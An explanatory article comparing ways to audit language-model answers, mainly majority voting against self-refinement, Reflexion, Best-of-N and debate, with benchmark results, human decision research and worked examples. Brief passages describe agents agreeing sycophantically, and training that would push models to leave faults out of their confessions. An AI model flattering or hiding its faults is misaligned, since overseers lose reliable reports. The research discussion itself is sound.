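The procedure that every audit has to beat is self-consistency, a vote among independent attempts at the same question. The attempts run at a temperature above zero so that they can differ, and a program returns the answer that appears most often. If yᵢ is the answer from attempt i,

answer = the y for which yᵢ = y in the most attempts

Suppose five attempts at the price problem give 75, 75, 80, 75 and 80. The majority vote is 75, and the model doesn't have to find the mistake in the two attempts that cancelled the percentages.

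### When the vote is wrong or impossible

Voting favours the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of giving the right answer, 75, and otherwise gives 80, a vote among five attempts is right 68 per cent of the time and a vote among 15 is right 79 per cent of the time. If the customer's note lowers the chance of 75 to 40 per cent, the votes are right 32 and 21 per cent of the time, so extra attempts make the vote less accurate.

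*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that self-consistency improves steadily with more attempts, but this depends on the right answer being the most likely one, and on hard questions it often isn't. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting backfired on 56.6 per cent of 198 graduate-level science questions for one family of small models and on 65.7 per cent for another.

The right answer can also win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example equivalent to drawing nine votes at random from 20 responses, eight of them right. The right answer wins 20.5 per cent of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8 per cent of the time if they all differ.

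Votes can tie, and some attempts end without a readable answer. Voting is hardly possible when the answers are long texts such as summaries, because two good ones are rarely identical, but one can sometimes vote on smaller parts instead. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) has a model correct the same text several times and keeps only the edits that recur often.

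### Seven methods against repeated sampling

In 2024, Wang and colleagues concluded that self-consistency often beat more elaborate methods on a similar budget, but they used only 100 questions per test and gave no confidence intervals. Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026, testing seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He used 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from the harder MATH-500.

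In two of the methods, the model doesn't check its reasoning: a single chain of thought, and Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes a plan first. In Self-Refine, the model criticized and rewrote its answer three times. Reflexion, in which the model tries again after rejecting its own answer, ran in its published form and in a forced version that always retried three times. In Best-of-N, the model wrote eight answers and then chose the best. In debate, three copies of the model read one another's solutions and updated their own, and then a vote decided the final answer.

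Mirzaei counted the tokens each method generated and used a curve built from 16 attempts per question to compare its accuracy with that of a vote using the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, for example, the 7B model used 536 tokens per attempt and 2,627 for Self-Refine, enough for about 4.9 attempts. Interpolating between the results for four and six attempts gives the vote an accuracy of 73.0 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for Self-Refine.

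The table shows each method's difference from the vote in percentage points. A dagger marks a difference that is still significant after correcting for the number of methods tested on the same model and questions.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
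| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7† | −5.1 | −3.6† | −6.3† |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Reflexion (forced) | −5.0 | −9.0† | −5.3† | −4.2 | −5.5† | −10.1† |
| Best-of-N | −7.7† | −8.1† | −4.9 | −14.1† | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | not tested | not tested |

No method was significantly better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was significantly worse. Under a stricter correction across all 36, only the two largest losses remain significant.

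Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-N all make the model inspect its own output, and they did worse than the vote in all 18 of their comparisons. Mirzaei chose this grouping after seeing the results, which makes the pattern less convincing. But the group chosen in advance, which has debate in place of Best-of-N, also did worse in all 16 of its comparisons.

Self-Refine mostly lost because its extra tokens didn't improve accuracy. In five of the six settings, it scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought, and in the sixth it got four fewer questions right. It used about five to six times as many tokens, and using them for a vote instead would have raised accuracy.

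### Counting the answers or choosing one

Best-of-N allows a particularly clean test, because one can take the eight answers the model chose from and count them instead. The answers are identical in both cases, so only the final step differs. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model and test | The model chooses | Vote | Lead of the vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 | 8.0 |
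| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 | 5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 | 2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 1.3 |

Mirzaei says the gap shrinks steadily as models grow, but it is largest at 3B. At 7B, the remaining differences could be due to chance. Part of the smallest model's problem was that it chose the first answer listed about three-quarters of the time.

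*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) defines an override of the vote as a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression if it does the opposite. On MATH-500, Mirzaei's 3B model overrode the vote on 48 questions, and the published percentages imply one rescue and 27 regressions. The 7B model made 24 overrides, with two rescues and four regressions. The net loss fell from 26 correct answers to two, mainly because the larger model disagreed with the vote less often. These numbers are too small to predict what a leading model would do.

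Training may change this. Mirzaei cites earlier work in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to check its own answers, beat the vote. The untrained 7B model matched the vote but did not beat it when choosing an answer, and scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below it when rewriting its answers.

### A method that never ran

Reflexion's good results on the smallest model (1.5B) are misleading because the model never reflected. After each answer, it had to reply "correct" or "incorrect", and it would retry only after "incorrect". It judged itself correct on all 300 questions, so its scores are those of a single chain of thought followed by a short verdict.

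The 3B model accepted its first answer on 77 per cent of GSM8K questions and 31 per cent of MATH-500 questions, so the same procedure acted much more often there. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy and cost would have concluded that reflection works well on very small models. A different judging prompt might have produced more rejections, but anyone testing a procedure in which the model decides when to act should report how often it does.

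### Limits on length and measures of cost

Mirzaei's results on MATH-500 are less reliable than those on GSM8K because each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens. Long solutions sometimes reached the limit before the final answer and were marked wrong. This affected single attempts much more than votes, since a vote needs only some of its attempts to finish.

The claim that nothing beat the vote depends partly on how one treats unfinished answers. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method had answered, Best-of-N at 7B went from 2.4 points behind the vote to 2.7 points ahead, a significant difference, and Plan-and-Solve at 3B was significantly ahead, by 8.5 points. Self-Refine at 7B was still 4.5 points behind, though no longer significantly. The remaining questions were easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

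Mirzaei's count also leaves out the text a model reads, and including it makes Best-of-N look worse at 1.5B and 3B. Including this text can change a comparison substantially. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a system that checks each step of a solution writes about 44,800 tokens per problem and reads about 71,600, while a single attempt writes about 5,300 and reads 800. The system therefore writes about eight times as many tokens as a single attempt, but reads and writes about 19 times as many in total.

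The checking system accepted 105 answers, of which 92 were correct, and self-consistency accepted 35, of which 29 were correct. The checking system's accuracy on accepted answers was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the difference could easily be chance because self-consistency accepted so few.

### CorrectBench

CorrectBench, the benchmark from *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (October 2025), seems to give the opposite result. It compares correction methods on seven tests of about 100 questions each, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with a single ordinary answer, calculated from the published scores for the six tests that have results for all these methods. RARR and RATT both use outside sources.

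| Method | Outside help | Average change (points) | Without GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | No | +8.0 | +5.2 |
| Chain-of-Verification | No | +6.6 | +4.1 |
| RARR | Yes | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| Reflexion with tools | Yes | +5.7 | +5.2 |
| RATT | Yes | +3.5 | +2.8 |
| RCI, another critique method | No | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Chain of thought | No | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Reflexion without tools | No | −11.4 | −13.8 |

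Self-Refine ranks first, but much of its lead comes from GPQA, where the average first score was only 18.6 per cent. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. If the researchers kept that format, something other than weak reasoning, such as unreadable answers, probably lowered the first scores and left the audits easy errors to fix.

CorrectBench also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Chain-of-Verification on HotpotQA, had a repair rate of 52.1 per cent and a damage rate of 6.7 per cent, which gives a break-even accuracy of 88.6 per cent. Claude's initial accuracy was 88.3 per cent, so the audit would gain almost nothing if these rates apply to the model's own answers. On GPQA, where Claude started at 32.3 per cent, the same calculation gives a gain of about 19 points.

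The main results don't compare the methods at equal token budgets or include a vote. On the MATH test, Chain-of-Verification scored 75.0 per cent with 2,019 tokens and a single answer scored 68.5 with 791, so Chain-of-Verification used as many tokens as two or three single answers. For some methods, even the total number of tokens is unclear. Reflexion without tools averages 1,460 tokens and 3.5 calls to the model, and the paper's efficiency score multiplies the two. That makes sense if 1,460 is the number of tokens per call, which would make the total about 5,100.

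### KnowledgeBerg

Self-Refine came last in the comparison by Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*. Their benchmark has 4,800 multiple-choice questions that look simple but require knowledge of a complete set, such as all 88 constellations, and several steps of reasoning about it. They tested 11 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A single answer was right 31.9 per cent of the time on average. These are the averages for three methods, calculated from the scores of the individual models:

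| Method | Smallest budget | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (4, 8 or 16 attempts) | 33.5 | 34.3 | 35.2 |
| Self-verification (4, 8 or 16 candidates) | 33.6 | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Self-Refine (1, 2 or 3 rounds) | 32.0 | 28.8 | 28.1 |

In self-verification, the model writes several answers and a verifier selects one. Self-verification was about as accurate as voting, which fits Mirzaei's finding that the difference between the two disappears in larger models. Retrieving documents for the model to read raised the average to at most 34.7 per cent.

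Zhang and colleagues didn't give the procedures equal compute either. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls, so the closest comparison is a vote over eight attempts, which scores about 6 points higher. A critique may be shorter than an attempt, in which case the two use less similar amounts of compute. But Self-Refine's second and third rounds lowered accuracy in every model, so adjusting for compute wouldn't make those rounds helpful.

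The gains from voting could also depend on the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average for a single answer to 34.1 per cent, better than a vote among four. If the attempts in the vote didn't have that instruction, adding it might have produced some of the same improvement with less computation.

### Dividing a budget between revising and starting again

A system can also combine the two approaches. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding when to stop revising an answer and start a new one. The system begins with four independent attempts. For each one, it uses a fixed prompt instructing the model to correct any errors and otherwise reproduce the solution exactly.

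The revisions run at zero temperature, so if one returns the same text word for word, further revisions will too. The system then keeps that answer as a vote and uses the rest of the budget for new attempts and their revisions. In the price problem, a revision might reproduce "the changes cancel" and 80 unchanged. Revising this attempt again would return 80 whether or not it is right, while a new attempt might reach 75.

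Bilal and colleagues compared the method with a vote at the same number of arithmetic operations, including those used to read text as well as to write it. At the largest budget, their main model, a 7B model trained for mathematics, was about equally accurate with both methods on three of five mathematics tests. On the other two, the vote was more accurate by up to 7.3 points.

On MATH-500, the new method used about 16 attempts per question and the vote about 97. On one graphics processor, the new method took a median of 78.5 seconds and the vote 176.5. With enough hardware, however, the attempts for a vote can run in parallel. When both methods had the same time limit, they were equally accurate and the vote used less than half as much computation as the new method.

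One of the examples shows how revision can correct a wrong majority. The question asks what kind of curve this equation describes:

(x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10

The curve is an ellipse, but the left side of its equation looks like the equation of a circle. "Circle" won the ordinary vote by 34 to 27, while "ellipse" won by 13 to 5 with revision. One attempt still gave "circle" as its answer after two revisions, although its working had by then correctly derived an ellipse. The third revision changed the answer to match the working.

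Whether revision beat the vote depended on how many answers it repaired and how many it damaged. Bilal and colleagues subtracted the number damaged from the number repaired and divided by the number of revisions. Their method beat the vote by an average of 1.3 points where the result was above 0.25 per cent, and lost by an average of 8.7 points where it was negative. On LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, the vote was better for all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

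Their method's largest gains came mostly from fixing the format of answers rather than from better reasoning. In two settings, Gemma 4 put only 37 to 41 per cent of its first answers in the required format, and revision raised this to at least 98 per cent. This produced gains of 7.0 to 14.5 points, which reflect the same grading problem that Chen and colleagues identified.

### Why the results can all hold

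Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Stav and colleagues and CorrectBench compare an audit with a single answer, while Mirzaei compares it with a vote among several answers using the same amount of compute. If an audit raises accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent but a vote would have reached 78, the audit looks helpful in the first comparison but not in the second.

Which procedure works better also depends on the task. Stav and colleagues found the largest gains on Boolean satisfiability, where answers are easy to check. Voting may also work poorly there, because a formula can have several solutions and correct attempts might not agree. On KnowledgeBerg, by contrast, a critique can't supply members of a set that the model doesn't know, but the right option can still get the most votes if the attempts go wrong in different ways.

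The gain from self-refinement also depends on the model's ability. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), the weakest model gained almost nothing, and the strongest had few errors left to correct on an easy test. Models in between gained more, but still little for the number of tokens used.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) claims that attempts made in sequence, each building on the previous one, beat self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent attempts, for the same amount of computation. Its method also takes a vote, but gives more weight to attempts in which the model's word predictions were more certain. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this weighting raised accuracy on GPQA from 70.2 to 74.2 per cent with six sequential attempts. The paper's other test, the AIME competition, has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The method isn't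 a pure audit, because it still ends in a vote.

### Leading models and open-ended work

None of these studies tests leading models at equal cost on open-ended work, such as a legal opinion or a long report. Mirzaei's models are tiny by current standards, and Bilal and colleagues used models of at most 9 billion parameters with extended reasoning switched off. Nearly all the questions have a single answer that a program can mark.

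Lee and colleagues come closest on the type of task, since RefineBench includes law and the humanities. They also tested several leading models of 2025, but they compared each model's later answers with its first one and didn't match costs. Their detailed scores show that revision can also make an answer less complete. Llama 3.1 405B met 37.1 per cent of the checklist requirements at first and 34.1 per cent by the fifth turn, although the share of answers that met every requirement hardly changed.

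Self-criticism may do better on open-ended tasks than in mathematics, as it did in Self-Refine's original tests. Mirzaei points out that when there is no majority answer to count, the alternative to self-criticism might be picking a draft at random, which is easier to beat than a vote. *ModeX* (2026) proposes a way to choose among several open-ended texts without a separate evaluator, and includes Self-Refine among its baselines for summarisation. A fair test would have a leading model use the same number of tokens either to revise one draft or to write several and choose between them, and have people judge the results without knowing which method produced them.

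## Where the procedures conflict and how to choose between them

No one could follow all these procedures at once, because some show the auditor the sentence "the changes cancel" while others hide it, and some press the model for faults while others tell it to leave good work alone. Most of these conflicts are older than language models, and philosophers, psychologists and accountants have argued about them in their own fields.

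### Showing the auditor everything or hiding the first answer

ICAEW's *Code of Ethics 2026*, which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes a "self-review threat", the danger that accountants won't properly evaluate earlier work done by themselves or someone else in their firm. A self-audit is self-review in this sense, and a fresh copy of the same model is like a colleague from the same firm. The copy hasn't seen the draft, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge.

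However, accountants read the books they audit. ICAEW defines objectivity as having regard to every relevant consideration and no others, which is a reason to hide the customer's note from the auditor but not the working. An auditor has to see the working to notice that it doesn't match the answer, as in a RAudit case where the working reaches 45 but the answer is 50. On the other hand, Gemma changed its answers much less often when it could see them.

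The choice depends on the kind of error one expects. Finding a contradiction within the text requires an auditor that reads it, but a blind check is better if the draft might sway the auditor. If both are used, the blind attempt should come first, because a session can't reliably ignore a draft it has already read. In the price problem, a blind session might reach 75. A second session could then compare the two derivations and find that they apply the cut to different amounts.

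### Hunting for faults or protecting right answers

The classic argument for looking for faults is in Popper's *Science* (1957), a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science. In 1919, Karl Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Adler said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper argues that a theory that can explain any case gains no support from explaining another one. Einstein's theory, by contrast, predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and astronomers could have found that they weren't.

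Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. Asking a model whether an answer of 80 looks right is not a serious attempt, because the model can nearly always produce an argument for 80. Backward verification, which works backwards from 80, is a better test because its result can contradict information in the question.

Popper also describes how people rescue a refuted theory by adding an assumption made up for the purpose. A model could similarly rescue the answer 80 by assuming that the shop takes both percentages from the original price, which contradicts the question.

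The same reasoning also counts against an auditor that always finds fault. If it would have objected to 75 as well, its objection to 80 is worth no more than Adler's explanation. Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an objection should count:

odds that the answer is wrong, after an objection = odds before × (share of wrong answers flagged / share of right answers flagged)

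The hypothetical auditor described earlier flags 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If the model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the auditor flags 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so 60 per cent of flagged answers are wrong. If the model gets 950 right, the auditor flags 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 24 per cent of flagged answers are wrong.

How hard the auditor should search for errors depends on how often the model's first answers are right and how often the auditor flags correct reasoning as wrong. A user who knows neither rate can still ask for objections and change the answer only when an objection names a specific step and a person or tool has confirmed that the step is wrong.

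### A fixed list or an open search

Open searches for faults are unreliable. *Self-Contrast* (2024) reports that when a model evaluated the same response several times, its feedback was highly inconsistent in 45.7 per cent of cases. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) concludes from earlier research that unguided models struggle to find where their reasoning goes wrong and need explicit guidance. But its subtitle refers to an "alignment tax" of constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a set format. A checklist of faults also misses any that aren't on it.

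In experiments on people, specific instructions have worked better than general ones. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) asked people to assess new evidence on social issues and, in a second experiment, to test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite of what they believed reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Similarly, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that when experts had seen a suggested value that could sway their own estimate, listing arguments against that value reduced its effect. For the customer's note, the equivalent would be to ask why the answer might not be 80.

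These results are consistent with the failure of the instruction "do not discriminate" in the self-blinding experiments, but they don't show that considering the opposite works on models. A model asked for reasons against a right answer may produce some and then abandon that answer because of them.

Lord and colleagues also tried giving people materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious, without telling them to consider it. *Self-Contrast* does something similar with models. The model solves the problem from several perspectives, compares the solutions, and turns their differences into a checklist. If one solution gives 80 and another 75, the checklist might include checking which amount the cut applies to. This makes the checklist specific to the problem, but it will miss any error that all the solutions share.

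Accountants use both a fixed list and open-ended inquiry. The ICAEW code lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement, but it also states that nobody can define every situation that creates one, and it requires accountants to keep "an inquiring mind". A fixed list makes most sense where the common errors are already known, and adding a final question about anything the list has missed takes little extra work.

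### Agreement as evidence or as a shared error

Suppose 75 and 80 seem equally likely beforehand, and each attempt is right 80 per cent of the time. If three independent attempts all give the same answer, the odds in its favour are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three take their answer from a single, equally reliable source, the odds are only 4 to 1, and further attempts won't improve them.

Chang and Geng try to detect unfounded agreement by looking at the evidence that two agents cite:

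overlap = pieces of evidence both agents cite / pieces of evidence either agent cites

Chang and Geng consider agreement healthy if the agents cite more of the same evidence as their answers converge, and a sign of sycophancy if this overlap falls. For example, two reviewers of a report might first cite studies A, B and C and studies B, C and D, so they share two of four studies. If they later agree but one cites only A and the other only D, the overlap is zero, and one of them may simply have given in.

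Low overlap in the evidence that two attempts cite is a reasonable warning sign, but checking for it can't detect a shared error. Two attempts at the price problem that both cite the customer's note overlap perfectly, even if the note misled them both. Low overlap can also be a good sign, because two studies with separate data support a conclusion better than one study cited twice. It matters more whether the attempts could have gone wrong in different ways, for example because they came from unrelated models or because one of them never saw the note.

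People in groups have the same problem. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power comes from unanimity, and that even a mistaken dissenter frees others to think for themselves. Many organisations therefore appoint a devil's advocate. Nemeth's experiments tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

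Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant saw arguments about how much compensation to award. The arguments seemed to come from other people, but the researchers had written them all in advance. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

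In that study, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. Real dissent was better than a devil's advocate, whether the advocate's own opinion matched the assigned role, differed from it or was unknown.

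Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups using dialectic inquiry, a method that sets a plan against a counter-plan. The study compared two kinds of staged dissent, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth.

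In Nemeth's first experiment, the words were the same, so the difference came from what people believed about the speaker. Such beliefs matter when a person reads objections that they know a model wrote on request, but we can't tell from these experiments whether they matter when one model reads another's objections. A simpler reason to prefer unprompted disagreement is that a model told to attack 80 would also have attacked 75, whereas a model that reaches 75 without being told to disagree has given some evidence that 80 is wrong.

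### Letting the model stop or fixing the number of rounds

If the model can choose when to stop, it can leave a good answer alone and save tokens, but it may also approve everything. The smallest model in Mirzaei's tests did this and never retried a question. A fixed number of rounds guarantees an audit but also makes the model reconsider correct answers. In every test, the version of Reflexion that always retried did worse than a vote that used the same amount of compute.

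The best stopping rule is a condition outside the model's control, such as a program passing its tests. Where no such condition exists, a small fixed limit is safer than letting the model decide when to stop, provided there is also a rule for what to do when the limit is reached.

For agents that reason well but still disagree, Chang and Geng suggest what they call an informed refusal, in which the system reports which answers remain in dispute, what evidence is missing, and what question would settle the matter. If the wording of the price problem had been ambiguous, the system could report that the answer is 75 or 80 and ask whether the shop takes the cut from the new price or the old one, which would be more useful to the customer than another round of argument.

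### Rewarding honest reports or using them as evidence

OpenAI rewards confessions separately from answers, which protects the honesty of the confessions but limits how a developer can use them. If the developer lowered the reward for every answer that a confession exposed, admitting a fault would reduce the model's reward, and training would encourage the model to leave faults out. The comparison to an anonymous tip line, which Willison quotes, holds only if the tips don't lead to punishment.

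A user's decision to throw away an answer because of a confession causes this problem only if the developer later trains the model on such decisions. It is therefore best to use confessions to find answers that need checking, and to keep the resulting decisions out of training.

The way a question is asked also affects what both people and models report. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 653 people to rate how strongly they and the average respondent showed various biases, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated themselves 4.20 on average and others 4.73. Over two experiments, the best-supported explanation for this gap was the wording of the questions rather than a failure of self-knowledge. The questions described each bias as something people in general show, so participants rated people in general as biased. A model asked whether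 a note could bias it may likewise be responding to the suggestion in the question.

### Packaged prompts

Some people have combined several of these traditions into ready-made audits. Product on Purpose's *Audit your reasoning* is a sequence of six steps that a person can follow by hand or give to a model. Here is how it might apply to the price problem:

| Step | What it involves | Price problem |
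|---|---|---|
| Evidence and inference | Label each claim as evidence, inference or assumption | "The changes cancel" is an inference |
| Ladder of inference | Trace a doubtful inference back to the data and find the riskiest leap | From "equal percentages" to "equal amounts" |
| Argument map | Write out reasons, unstated premises and objections | Unstated premise: both percentages apply to 80 |
| Red team | Make the strongest case against the conclusion | The cut applies to 100 |
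| Real dissent | Find a person who actually disagrees | Someone who worked out 75 independently |
| Natural frequencies | Turn probabilities into counts of cases | Not needed |

Product on Purpose is unusually clear that sorting claims doesn't verify the evidence, that a valid structure doesn't make its premises true, and that a model can't supply real dissent. The last point is close to Nemeth's finding. The page offers no controlled evidence that its sequence of steps improves decisions, and an early mistake can make the later steps ineffective. The second step examines only conclusions that the first step labelled as inferences, so if the model labels "the changes cancel" as evidence, the second step will skip it.

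Two prompts posted on an online forum also have the model calculate a score. One is a long block of abbreviated rules for tracking beliefs, sources and signs of manipulation. It tells the model to run a verification step when its certainty falls below a threshold. The prompt's creator had tested it only informally and had low to moderate confidence that it reduces false statements.

Under this prompt, the model calculates certainty by adding weighted inputs, such as consensus and quality of sources, and converting the sum x into a number between 0 and 1. The usual function for this is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If each input is also between 0 and 1, the highest possible sum is about 0.77, which gives a certainty of 0.68. But certainty counts as "strong" only at 0.94 or above, so no answer can qualify. A model that reports a certainty of 0.95 under this prompt can't have calculated it with the formula.

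The other prompt multiplies a truth score by a support score. The model lists at least three rival hypotheses, gives each a prior probability (how likely it is before considering the evidence), and estimates how likely the evidence would be under each one. Suppose a model that believes the changes cancel gives the answers 80, 75 and 85 priors of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and likelihoods of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the support for 80 is

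(0.80 × 0.9) / (0.80 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89

With a truth score of 0.95, the final score is 0.85. If the model had favored 75 and swapped its numbers for the two answers, the support for 80 would have been 0.09. The calculation is correct both times, but the model supplies every number in it, so the result is still a self-report. Multiplying it by a truth score from the same model counts the same judgment twice. The truth scores are also imprecise. The creator gives a full 1 to the claim that the moon is round like a cheese wheel, although a cheese wheel is a flat cylinder.

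Such a score can become useful if someone tests it on many questions with known answers and finds that high-scoring answers are right more often than low-scoring ones. Listing rival answers may also help in itself, because it makes the model consider 75. Neither creator offers a controlled test of these benefits.

### A scheduling puzzle

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev must each work one day from Monday to Thursday. Ana works before Ben, Dev works the day after Ana, Chloe can't work on Monday, and Ben can't work on Thursday. The model proposes Ana, Dev, Chloe, Ben.

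A fixed list of checks is best here because the puzzle supplies it. A fresh session, or preferably a short program, should receive the four constraints and the proposed schedule without the model's reasoning, and check each constraint. The schedule meets the first three but fails the fourth because it gives Ben Thursday. The model swaps Ben and Chloe, and the checker then tests all four constraints again, since a repair can break one that passed before. The new schedule, Ana, Dev, Ben, Chloe, meets them all. Stav and colleagues found the largest gains from revision on this kind of problem.

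The audit should stop as soon as every constraint passes, because asking for more faults after that can only do harm. If three repairs fail, it is better to start again or to have a program try all 24 possible orders, which would also show whether the puzzle has a solution. A vote is less suitable because a puzzle can have several valid schedules.

The main sign of failure is that the checker approves a constraint without naming the days involved. Another is that repairs keep breaking and fixing the same two constraints. If the schedule passes but people still complain, someone should compare the list of constraints with the original request, because the model may have copied "the day after" as "some day after".

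### A hiring recommendation

Suppose an employer asks a model whether to interview an applicant for a bookkeeping job, and the application reveals that she is a woman. Her gender is irrelevant, so the auditor shouldn't see it. Christian and Mazor's experiments showed that telling the model to ignore it is not enough.

The employer should first write down what the job requires. A person then removes names, pronouns and other clues from the application, and a fresh session compares the redacted version with the requirements. Every application needs the same treatment, including those from men. In Christian and Mazor's tests, mentioning race and gender at all made Qwen more likely to say yes on average, so redacting only some applications could put those applicants at a disadvantage.

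The employer can also test for bias directly by submitting two versions of the full application, one as a woman's and one as a man's. Christian and Mazor point out that this is impossible with a human recruiter, who can't set aside what they already know and judge the same case again. With a model, the test can reveal bias in a single decision, but each version needs several runs because answers can vary by chance.

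The employer should fix the number of runs beforehand, say five for each application, and accept the most frequent recommendation from the redacted version. Otherwise, they could keep asking until the model gave the answer they wanted. The only good reason to depart from the result is that the redaction removed a relevant fact, such as a qualification, in which case the employer should restore it and repeat the runs.

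The procedure has failed if the recommendation changes when only the applicant's gender changes, or if exceptions to the blind result mostly favour the same group. The model's statement that gender played no part isn't evidence either way. The employer should also read a few redacted applications, because redaction can easily miss phrases that reveal gender, such as "captain of the women's football team".

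### A policy memo

Some tasks, such as writing a memo for a city council on whether to make its buses free, have no answer key and produce texts too long for a simple vote to work. The evidence for any procedure is weakest for these tasks, and the procedure below rests more on the human studies than on tests of models.

The model should begin with notes on both sides. M. Anne Britt of Northern Illinois University describes an experiment in which 86 people wrote essays for or against a proposal. Those told to research both sides used significantly more information from the side they were arguing against. People's notes predicted how one-sided their essays were, but the way they searched did not. For the council, two separate sessions could each collect the best evidence for one side before a third writes the draft.

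The next step is to separate facts from inferences and check the facts against their sources. For example, the memo might claim that free buses cut car traffic in another city, which someone can look up. Following Popper, the memo should also state what would show that the recommendation is wrong, such as no fall in car trips after a year. Then a different model, and if possible a person who actually opposes free buses, should write objections. The reviser should change only the passages that a confirmed objection affects.

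Two rounds of objections are a sensible limit. The number is a judgement, but Lee and colleagues found that models gained almost nothing from further turns without outside feedback. The review can end after one round if nobody has found an unsupported claim or an objection that would change the recommendation. Any remaining disagreement should go into the memo in the form of an informed refusal, listing the options still open, the missing evidence, and the question that would decide between them. The council might learn, for instance, that the choice depends on whether new passengers would otherwise have driven or walked.

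An audit may be failing if the recommendation never changes but the reasons for it change after every objection. Popper warned about this kind of rescue. It may also be failing if the recommendation follows whichever critic wrote last. To test the audit another way, the council can have several readers compare the first draft with the final version without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the final version, the audit has probably made the memo longer without improving it.
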